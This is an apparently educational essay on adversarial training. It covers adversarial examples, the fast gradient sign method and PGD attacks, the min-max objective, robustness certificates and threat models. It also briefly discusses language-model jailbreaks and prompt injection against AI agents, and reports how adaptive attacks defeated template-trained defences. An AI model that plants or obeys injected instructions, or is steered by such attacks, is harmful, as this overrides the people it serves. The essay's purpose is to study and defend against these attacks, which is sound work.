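# When adversarial training is the right tool: stating an adversarial objective precisely enough to optimise against

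## Adversarial examples, and what it means to train on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable on inputs chosen to make it fail. At each training step, a search finds inputs on which the current model does badly, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to do better on them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and have since applied it to large language models, where a typical failure is a chatbot helping with a crime when its developers trained it to refuse.

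A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and usually written θ. An image classifier takes in a picture x and gives a probability for each of its labels. Training it requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. A common loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. If a picture shows a panda, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives "panda" a probability of 0.1.

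The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus can give a gradient with one entry per pixel of the input image. Anyone who wants the model to fail can use that gradient to change the image in the direction that raises the loss, until the loss is high.

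### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, framed the search for adversarial examples as an optimisation problem. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they sought the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could not solve the problem exactly, but an approximate method found hard-to-see changes for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They altered a random handful of pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and it then labelled all of them "ostrich".

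An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says that the original and altered pictures can seem identical to the human eye.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that made no errors on its training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel brought its accuracy to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The adversarial changes also carried over between networks. Examples made for one network and scaled up to 0.1 per pixel fooled a second network, trained on entirely different images,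 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore not need access to the model under attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Because this shift grows with the number of pixels, it can be large for an image with many pixels even when ε is small.

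This account suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. Compute the gradient with respect to the picture once, then move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss. In the best-known demonstration, a network that recognised a panda labelled the altered picture "gibbon", with ε set to 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce this example.

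### Two ways to measure a change

These two papers used different definitions of "small". Szegedy and colleagues minimised the l2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Goodfellow and colleagues limited the l-infinity norm (also called the max norm), which is the largest change in any single pixel.

Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The change is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l-infinity norm is 0.04, the largest absolute change to any pixel.

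If the attacker moves all three pixels by 0.04, the l-infinity norm is still 0.04, but the l2 norm rises to about 0.07. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.04 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.04 and an l2 norm of 1.12. An l-infinity limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as each change is small. An l2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. All the changes of size at most ε under a given norm form a norm ball of radius ε, and the choice of norm and radius determines which attacks are allowed.

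Goodfellow and colleagues then trained against their own attack. At each update they computed new adversarial examples for the current weights and weighted them equally with the clean images in the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on those examples, so the gain came from searching for inputs that fool the network rather than from adding noise.

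The 17.9% may understate the worst-case error, because it was measured against a one-step attack and a longer search could find worse inputs inside the same ball. The usual longer search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, review the decade after 2014 and find that later evaluations exposed most newly proposed heuristic defences as flawed, often with attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

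### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. The model stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, and first replaces every token in the prompt with its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous ones, mixing in information from other positions in the text. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are called hidden activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the next-token probabilities for its tokens, and the negative logarithm of that product is used as a loss.

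Embeddings and hidden activations are lists of numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, and a search can adjust them in small steps, as it does with pixels. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, only replace it with another, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) therefore treats methods that modify embeddings or internal states as a separate category, borrowed from computer vision. Early vision research also perturbed hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues improved their network's accuracy only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, and found those for the higher layers the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing the input, because their networks could make the activations of a perturbed hidden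 layer so large that the perturbation no longer mattered.

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce the forbidden output anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a user who designs such prompts to elicit objectionable content. The prompt may present the request as part of a story or add a string of odd characters found by a search.

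The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, defines it as the share of attack prompts that elicit the behaviour in question, where a second program, the judge, marks each response 1 or 0. An ordinary classifier needs no judge, since its ASR can be the share of correct predictions that an attack turns into wrong ones.

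An ASR means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs generally count a request as a success if any attempt at it works. An attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. They chose 392 because an earlier paper had compared two jailbreak methods, with ASRs of 89% and 31%, after giving one method 392 responses per request and the other only one.

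### Three practices under one name

People use "adversarial training" to mean at least three things. In the strict sense, the one Goodfellow and colleagues meant, developers search for new attacks against the latest version of the model at every update. A second practice, which takes less compute, is to generate a set of attacks once, store it and mix it into the training data. Many developers of language models instead run a round of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to elicit bad behaviour, and then fine-tune the model on the attacks that worked.

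These approaches can be hard to tell apart. Mazeika and colleagues keep a pool of 180 jailbreak prompts throughout training. At each update, they take eight prompts from the pool, run five steps of search on them against the current model, and then train on the results. This is adversarial training in the strict sense, even though the prompts come from a stored pool. Reusing prompts saves time, because their attack needs about 20 minutes to build one from scratch. Red-teaming can also come in several rounds. They mention a project that generated new attacks four times during training, but the attacks stayed fixed between rounds while the model changed.

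*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) shows that training on a stored set of attacks can fail badly. Its models predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the attacks shift numerical fields such as age and hours worked. For the stored version, Rivas and Frank made ten attacked copies of the data against a frozen ordinary model, then trained a new network on the clean and attacked data together. For the strict version, they made new attacks against the network at every training step. They then attacked each finished network at ε = 0.3, measured in standardised units. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

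| Training of the small network | Balanced accuracy, clean data | Balanced accuracy, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 78.27% | 62.75% | 18.64% |
| Stored attacks | 78.61% | 4.45% | 93.61% |
| Fresh attacks at every step | 77.53% | 74.20% | 3.30% |

Training on stored attacks left the network far more vulnerable than having no defence, and its score on clean data did not reveal the problem. This is plausibly because the stored changes contain information about the correct label. Each change pushes a record away from its true class according to the frozen model, so a new network can learn to infer the label from the change, and a fresh attack can then imitate such a change to mislead the network. The evidence comes from one dataset, and only averages survive for training on stored attacks, but the gap is very large.

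Language models show a similar gap. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The paper tests Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on injections built from fixed templates. On an 8-billion-parameter model with this defence, template attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, but three adaptive attacks, which use the model's own responses to improve, succeeded between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. Some of that difference might come from the number of tries, since the template test allowed six per example and two of the adaptive attacks allowed 800. But the third allowed only ten and had the highest success rate. Chen and colleagues reduced the three rates to between 7.0% and 12.3% by training on fresh attacks at every step and using a new loss function.

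They also saved the injections that their search had found against the 8-billion-parameter model and used them, unchanged, to train a 27-billion-parameter one. Adaptive attacks on the larger model succeeded between 1.8% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% to 94.0% for the same model with Meta-SecAlign. So a stored set can still be quite useful if its attacks are strong. These attacks came from up to 240 attempts each against a model that was itself adapting, and they are in readable English, which probably transfers between models better than small numerical shifts do. Stored pools for jailbreaks are often more modest. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, uses one role-play prompt per harmful request for each model family and doesn't update the prompts as the defended model changes.

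Even the good stored set depended on someone first running the search against a model that was still changing. Only adversarial training in the strict sense optimises against an adversary that adapts to the model during training, and it requires a precise objective from the start, which the looser practices can put off. A red team can start from a vague brief and recognise trouble when it appears, but an automatic search needs a definition of which inputs it may try and how to score them, and the weight update needs a specification of what the model should have done instead.

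For the panda, the three answers are easy to give: the attacker may use any picture within ε of the original, the attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label, and the right label is "panda". Even so, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first define precisely which attacks a model should resist, and only then discuss training. None of the three answers is obvious for a chatbot that any stranger can type to, but someone still has to write them down before the search can run.

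## The min-max objective and how it is optimised

Many early defences started from one known attack and looked for a way to block it, which gives no assurance against the next one. Mądry and colleagues instead built their definition of the allowed attacks, which they call an attack model, into the training objective:

min_θ E_{(x,y)~D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the picture x with the change δ added, when the right label is y. The perturbation set S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The max is the inner problem, which is to find the δ in S that raises the loss most, and attacking a fixed network means solving this problem. E is an average over pictures and labels from D, the distribution of inputs that the network will meet, though in practice the average is taken over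 the training set. The min is the outer problem, solved by training a robust network, which is to find the weights θ that make this averaged worst-case loss as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to Abraham Wald, a statistician who published on minimising the maximum risk in 1945.

The optimisation cannot correct a badly chosen S. If S contains only the zero change, the max disappears and the formula describes ordinary training. If S is so large that the attacker can turn a horse into a ship, no weights can make the loss small, because the same picture would need two labels. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose an l-infinity ball around each picture as a rough approximation of the set of pictures that look like it, and left better measures of similarity to later research. Whether a norm ball is the right set depends on the kind of input, and S could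 also contain changes to a language model's token embeddings.

### A case solved by hand

The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. For example, a classifier with two inputs might predict +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is this sum multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. With weights (2, −1), input (1, 0.5) and label +1, the margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

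Now let an attacker move each input by at most ε. The two inputs contribute to the total separately, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. The first has a positive weight, so the attacker lowers it. The second has a negative weight, so the attacker raises it. Stopping short of the full ε would only waste part of the allowance. The margin therefore falls by 2ε + 1ε = 3ε. In general it falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is their l1 norm, ‖w‖₁:

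worst margin = y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₁

At ε = 0.3 the worst input is (0.7, 0.8), with a margin of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. At ε = 0.5 it is (0.5, 1.0), with a margin of zero. So for any ε below 0.5, no allowed change can flip the prediction on this input, and we can show this without trying any attacks.

The worst-case margin also depends on which norm limits the attacker. With an l2 limit instead, the margin falls by ε times the l2 norm of the weights, which is √5, or about 2.24. At ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is about 0.83 rather than 0.6.

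The formula also shows that robust training, unlike ordinary training, subtracts ε times the size of each weight from the margin, whatever the input. A weight still adds to the margin when its input has the right sign, but if the input's typical signal is smaller than ε, the attacker can remove more than the weight adds. The best robust classifier may therefore ignore that input, even though using it improves accuracy on clean data.

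*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that exact solutions of this kind exist for some convex losses but not in general. For a deep network, the loss has many peaks inside the ball, so an attacker has to search for a high-loss perturbation.

### Searching for the worst change

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the linear solution to a network. It approximates the loss around x as linear, with the entries of the gradient as slopes, and solves that simpler problem exactly. This single step finds the true worst case for a linear classifier, but for a network it works only to the extent that the loss is nearly linear across the ball, which Mądry and colleagues found was often the case when ε was small.

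PGD recomputes the gradient after each of its short steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity ball, this means clipping each pixel's change to the range [−ε, ε]. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps on an image file's brightness scale. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) follows the current training recipe of ten PGD steps of 2/255. Together the steps can cover 20/255, more than the ball's full width of 16/255, so a pixel that starts on the wrong side of the ball can still reach the other. *Adversarial Robustness Limits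 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

It is tempting to save most of that cost by training against the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with the same wide network and the same ε each time:

| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD with 20 steps |
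|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD with 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained against the one-step attack did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that the attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them, and the changes leak the right label. The same thing plausibly happened to the census models that Rivas and Frank trained on stored attacks. The one-step attacks were generated anew at every update, so using new attacks is not enough if the search for them is weak.

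To test whether PGD is strong enough for the inner maximisation, Mądry and colleagues checked how much its result depends on where it starts. They took five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that the inner problem is tractable in practice, although maximising such a function could be intractable in theory.

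The experiment used only five images, and it shows only that PGD's results are consistent across runs. All 100,000 runs could miss an isolated peak that gradients don't lead to. Mądry and colleagues accept this, and conjecture only that no attack relying on gradients will find much worse inputs than PGD does. Restarts were still useful, since inputs with similar losses can be classified differently. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% of digits correctly against 40 steps from a single start, but only 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

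### From the worst input to the weights

Once the search finds a bad input, training takes an ordinary gradient step on it. The step ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes the worst input, so it isn't obvious that this should work.

The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one picture with change δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over all δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that g has a gradient with respect to θ which varies continuously, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

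∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst input, so we can ignore how that input moves as the weights change. We can check this with the linear classifier. Its worst margin, w · x − ε‖w‖₁, has the gradient x − ε · sign(w), which at ε = 0.3 is (1, 0.5) − (0.3, −0.3) = (0.7, 0.8). This is the attacked input, which is also the gradient of the margin when that input is held fixed.

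Neural networks break these conditions in several ways. Common components such as rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss, so its gradient does not vary continuously. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD also returns a local peak rather than the true maximum. They argue that this peak is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply, because nobody solves the inner problem exactly, but that the training seems to work.

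A deeper problem arises when several changes to the input are tied for the worst. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, even when there are ties. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, because such a step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

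A linear classifier shows how. Take weights (1, 0), input (0.4, 0.1), label +1 and ε = 0.3. The worst margin is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and it is the same for every allowed value of the second input because the second weight is zero. Suppose the search returns (0.1, 0.4). A gradient step there moves the weights in proportion to (0.1, 0.4), say to (1.1, 0.4), and the margin at that point rises to 0.27. But the attacker can now lower the second input instead, and at (0.1, −0.2) the margin is only 0.03. A smaller step also reduces the worst margin, though by less, since moving the weights by s × (0.1, 0.4) leaves it at 0.1 − 0.07s.

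The proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and wrongly infers that moving the opposite way must lower it. That inference holds for a smooth function, but a maximum over several functions has a kink where they tie, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions, as the absolute value of t does at t = 0. With steps of ordinary size, a near-tie can cause the same problem. The 100,000 restarts found many separate peaks of almost equal height, which suggests that near-ties are common.

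It is less clear how much this matters in practice. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that adversarial training is a subgradient method. A single step of such a method can increase the loss, but the method can still reach the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. However, convexity does not guarantee convergence for every version of the procedure. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a version in which the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They prove that even with a linear classifier this process may never converge, although a robust solution exists.

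The case for using this method on deep networks is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that handles ties correctly, and on CIFAR-10 it improved robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

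### Scores since 2017

The results were a large advance in 2017. At ε = 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, while an ordinary network got 6.4% right under the one-step attack. The equivalent figure for their CIFAR-10 network was 45.8%. Their smallest networks could be accurate with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every picture. Even a perfect search for attacks cannot help a network that is too small to separate whole balls of pictures rather than single pictures.

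Their CIFAR-10 figure has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower figure if somebody finds a better attack. Its figure for the 2017 method is 44.04%, less than two points below the original result. AutoAttack doesn't consist only of PGD runs, so this small gap is better evidence than the restarts were that PGD gets close to the true maximum on such networks. Four other published defences on the list score below 2%.

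As of 2026, the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 entry, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean pictures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures, for a model the leaderboard does not list. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the paper reports 44.07% under attack, while the leaderboard's best is 42.66%. ImageNet has far more and larger photographs, and researchers usually test on it with half the radius, 4/255. Huang and colleagues reach 56.42% at that radius.

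These networks still minimise a close relative of the 2017 objective. Much of the progress has come from bigger networks and far more data, nearly all of it synthetic. Wu and colleagues trained the same network with different mixtures of real and generated pictures. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with the original CIFAR-10 training set alone and 73.77% when nine in ten pictures were generated. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic pictures for their best model. The extra data helps because adversarial training overfits badly, and accuracy under attack on new pictures can drop while the training loss is still falling.

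Robust models are also less accurate on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Most current recipes manage this trade-off with a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean picture to β times a penalty for giving a different prediction on the attacked one. Choosing β therefore requires a judgement about how much clean accuracy is worth relative to robustness. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while accuracy under attack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3.

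Accuracy on attacked pictures may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs, and the curves level off near 90% however much computing power is used. They estimate that reaching even that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its label. Some of the remaining error therefore comes from the choice of S rather than from the networks.

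### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

If the true worst-case loss on a picture is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network on that picture. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has invented yet, which is the great attraction of the min-max objective, but it doesn't cover changes outside S. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had become a simple brightness threshold. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than ε, an attacker who stays within the ball cannot push it past the threshold. This works well for ε = 0.3, but accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could go slightly further.

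Training against attacks under one norm only partly protects against attacks under another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker with an l2 limit of 0.5 can change one of them by 0.5, about 16 times what an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. Huang and colleagues list a large network trained against l-infinity attacks that gets 69.78% accuracy under such l2 attacks. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the leaderboard's best network for the l2 limit has the same basic architecture and gets 84.97%.

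The guarantee also depends on knowing the true maximum, and a search gives only a lower bound on it. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that picture, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the real robust accuracy, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds a better attack. MeanSparse, a RobustBench entry that modifies the activations of an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the list, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators added attacks built against a related model.

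Certificates give an upper bound on the damage. A certificate is a proof that no change in S can alter the prediction on a given picture. For the linear classifier, the worst-margin formula is itself a certificate. For a network, one approach is to work out the range of values each pixel can take and carry these ranges through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin between the right class and each other class. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts a picture as certified only if all of these lower bounds are positive.

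Bounds of this sort are safe but often loose. Suppose a network's margin is a − b + 0.3, where a and b are copies of the same pixel, whose value can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The two copies always cancel, so the true margin is 0.3. A method that tracks the ranges of a and b separately has to allow for a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 at once, so it gets a lower bound of −0.3 and can't certify the picture. Such errors build up across a deep network. A failed certificate, like a failed attack, therefore doesn't settle whether the network is robust on that picture.

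Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier finds a proof of robustness. Accuracy under attack can never be lower, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so when they are close, it is known almost exactly. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested 200 CIFAR-10 pictures on a network trained to be easy to certify. At a radius of 1/255, the better of two verifiers proved 50% of them safe, and the network still classified 51% correctly under PGD attack, so only two pictures were undecided. At 2/255 both figures were 39.5%, so none were undecided.

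Networks built for certification tend to be much less accurate. The network in that test got only 54% of clean pictures right. At the standard radius of 8/255, RobustBench lists a certified model with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so the proven bound is nearly tight, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The best adversarially trained networks keep more than 70% accuracy under attack. Other certificates rely on random noise and give a statistical bound instead of a strict proof. For these, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture, which would be slow in everyday use. Someone choosing a defence today can therefore have a modest accuracy figure with a proof, or a much higher one that relies on known attacks having failed. Both figures apply only to the specified S.

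## What a threat model has to state

The perturbation set S specifies how far an attacker may change an input, but not what the attacker wants or knows. Security researchers put all three into a threat model, which states the conditions under which a defence should hold and what it guarantees under them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

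The attacker's goal determines which outputs count as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, wants a virus scanner to classify the malware as harmless, and gains nothing if the scanner flags someone else's harmless program.

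The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the weights and everything else about the model, to black-box access, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities are what the attacker can change or use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six in its taxonomy of attacks: control over the training data, training labels, model weights, source code or test-time inputs, and the ability to query the model. Adversarial training deals with attackers who change inputs at test time, so an attacker who can tamper with the training data calls for a different defence.

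### Claims that can be refuted

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Suppose a company says only that its classifier is robust, and a critic produces an altered photograph that fools it. The company can reply that the alteration was too large, or that no real attacker would have had the weights, and it can say the same about the next photograph. If "robust" instead means robust to everything, the claim is easy to refute, because an attacker without limits could flip bits in the stored weights or paint over the subject of the photograph entirely.

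Now suppose the company claims at least 70% accuracy when an attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by at most 8/255. Both sides then know which experiment would disprove the claim. To refute such a claim, a critic has to stay within its limits. If someone claims that a defence withstands changes with an l2 norm of up to 1.5, a critic might find an attack that exceeds this limit while changing each pixel by less than 0.1. The finding may show that the defence is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues would not call it a break, because the claim didn't cover such changes.

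The evidence needed to refute a claim also depends on the claim's form. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a certificate covers every allowed change to one picture, so a single counterexample refutes it. An accuracy of 70% under attack means the model already misclassifies three pictures in ten, so a single misclassified picture does not refute that figure. A critic would need a stronger attack that uses only the allowed changes and brings average accuracy below 70%.

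### How much the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design except a key is public. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and if queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Assuming white-box access is also the cautious choice, since a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, while a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

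Real attackers usually have less access than researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attack types it studied were possible in practice, but researchers tended to assume, for instance, more queries than real systems allow. The paper also recommends that threat models include the cost of an attack, because people attack only when the benefit exceeds it.

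Even if real attackers probably won't have the model's weights, that is a weak reason to train against a weaker attacker. The developer already has the weights, so a white-box search needs no extra access, and the result still holds if the weights leak. But the likely attacker matters when someone decides how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

Recent threat models divide the attacker's knowledge and capabilities more finely. *SoK* (2026), which covers privacy attacks that exploit a system's explanations of its predictions, separates what the attacker knows about the model from what the system returns. A service can hide its weights and still return the gradient of its output with respect to the input as an explanation. Calling an attacker who receives this gradient "black-box" understates the information available, while "white-box" wrongly implies access to the weights. Schwinn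 and colleagues also include the computation an attack needs.

For systems that act over time, the timing of the attack also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models, which are learned predictors of what will happen if a robot or other agent takes a given action. Their threat model has six entries, including the stage at which the attacker gets in and whether the attack survives later retraining. They class a test of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence as non-adaptive, and do not accept it as support for claims about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

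### What the attacker may submit, and who moves first

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed account of the attacker's options. They distinguish five action spaces, from the most restricted attacker to the least, and look for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
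|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with a change that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to get past both a face-recognition camera and security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
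| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Some attackers can only perturb an input they are given, but a spammer can write a message from scratch. That message has no original x to put a norm ball around, so the min-max formula, which begins by drawing an x from the data, does not directly apply.

The order of play matters too. Suppose a spammer can disguise the word "casino" with either of two misspellings, and a very simple filter can block only one. If the spammer commits first, the filter blocks that spelling and stops every message. If the filter commits first, the spammer uses the other spelling and every message gets through. Moving second is never a disadvantage, which in symbols is

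max_δ min_θ L(θ, δ) ≤ min_θ max_δ L(θ, δ)

In each expression, the inner player moves second. Adversarial training puts the max inside, so it prepares the model for an attacker who responds to the finished weights.

The defender's problem is much easier if the attacker has to go first, because any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them like any other data. Gilmer and colleagues think unclear rules on this point wasted a good deal of effort. Several papers proposed ways to detect adversarial examples without saying whether the attacker could adapt to the detector, and later researchers broke many of them by adapting. In practice the game often repeats, as when spammers and filters keep responding to each other, so retraining quickly may help a filter more than withstanding every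 possible message.

### Two threat models written out

The first system is a camera that classifies objects, and its attacker can add faint noise to the pictures. Its entries below largely follow the threat model in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. The second system is an automated filter that compares live streams with a pay-per-view boxing match and shuts down the copies. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams the match to people who have not paid. These viewers want the pirate to succeed, and will put up with odd cropping or a camera pointed at a television.

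| Entry | Camera classifier | Pirated-video filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | The answer "no match" for a copy of the match |
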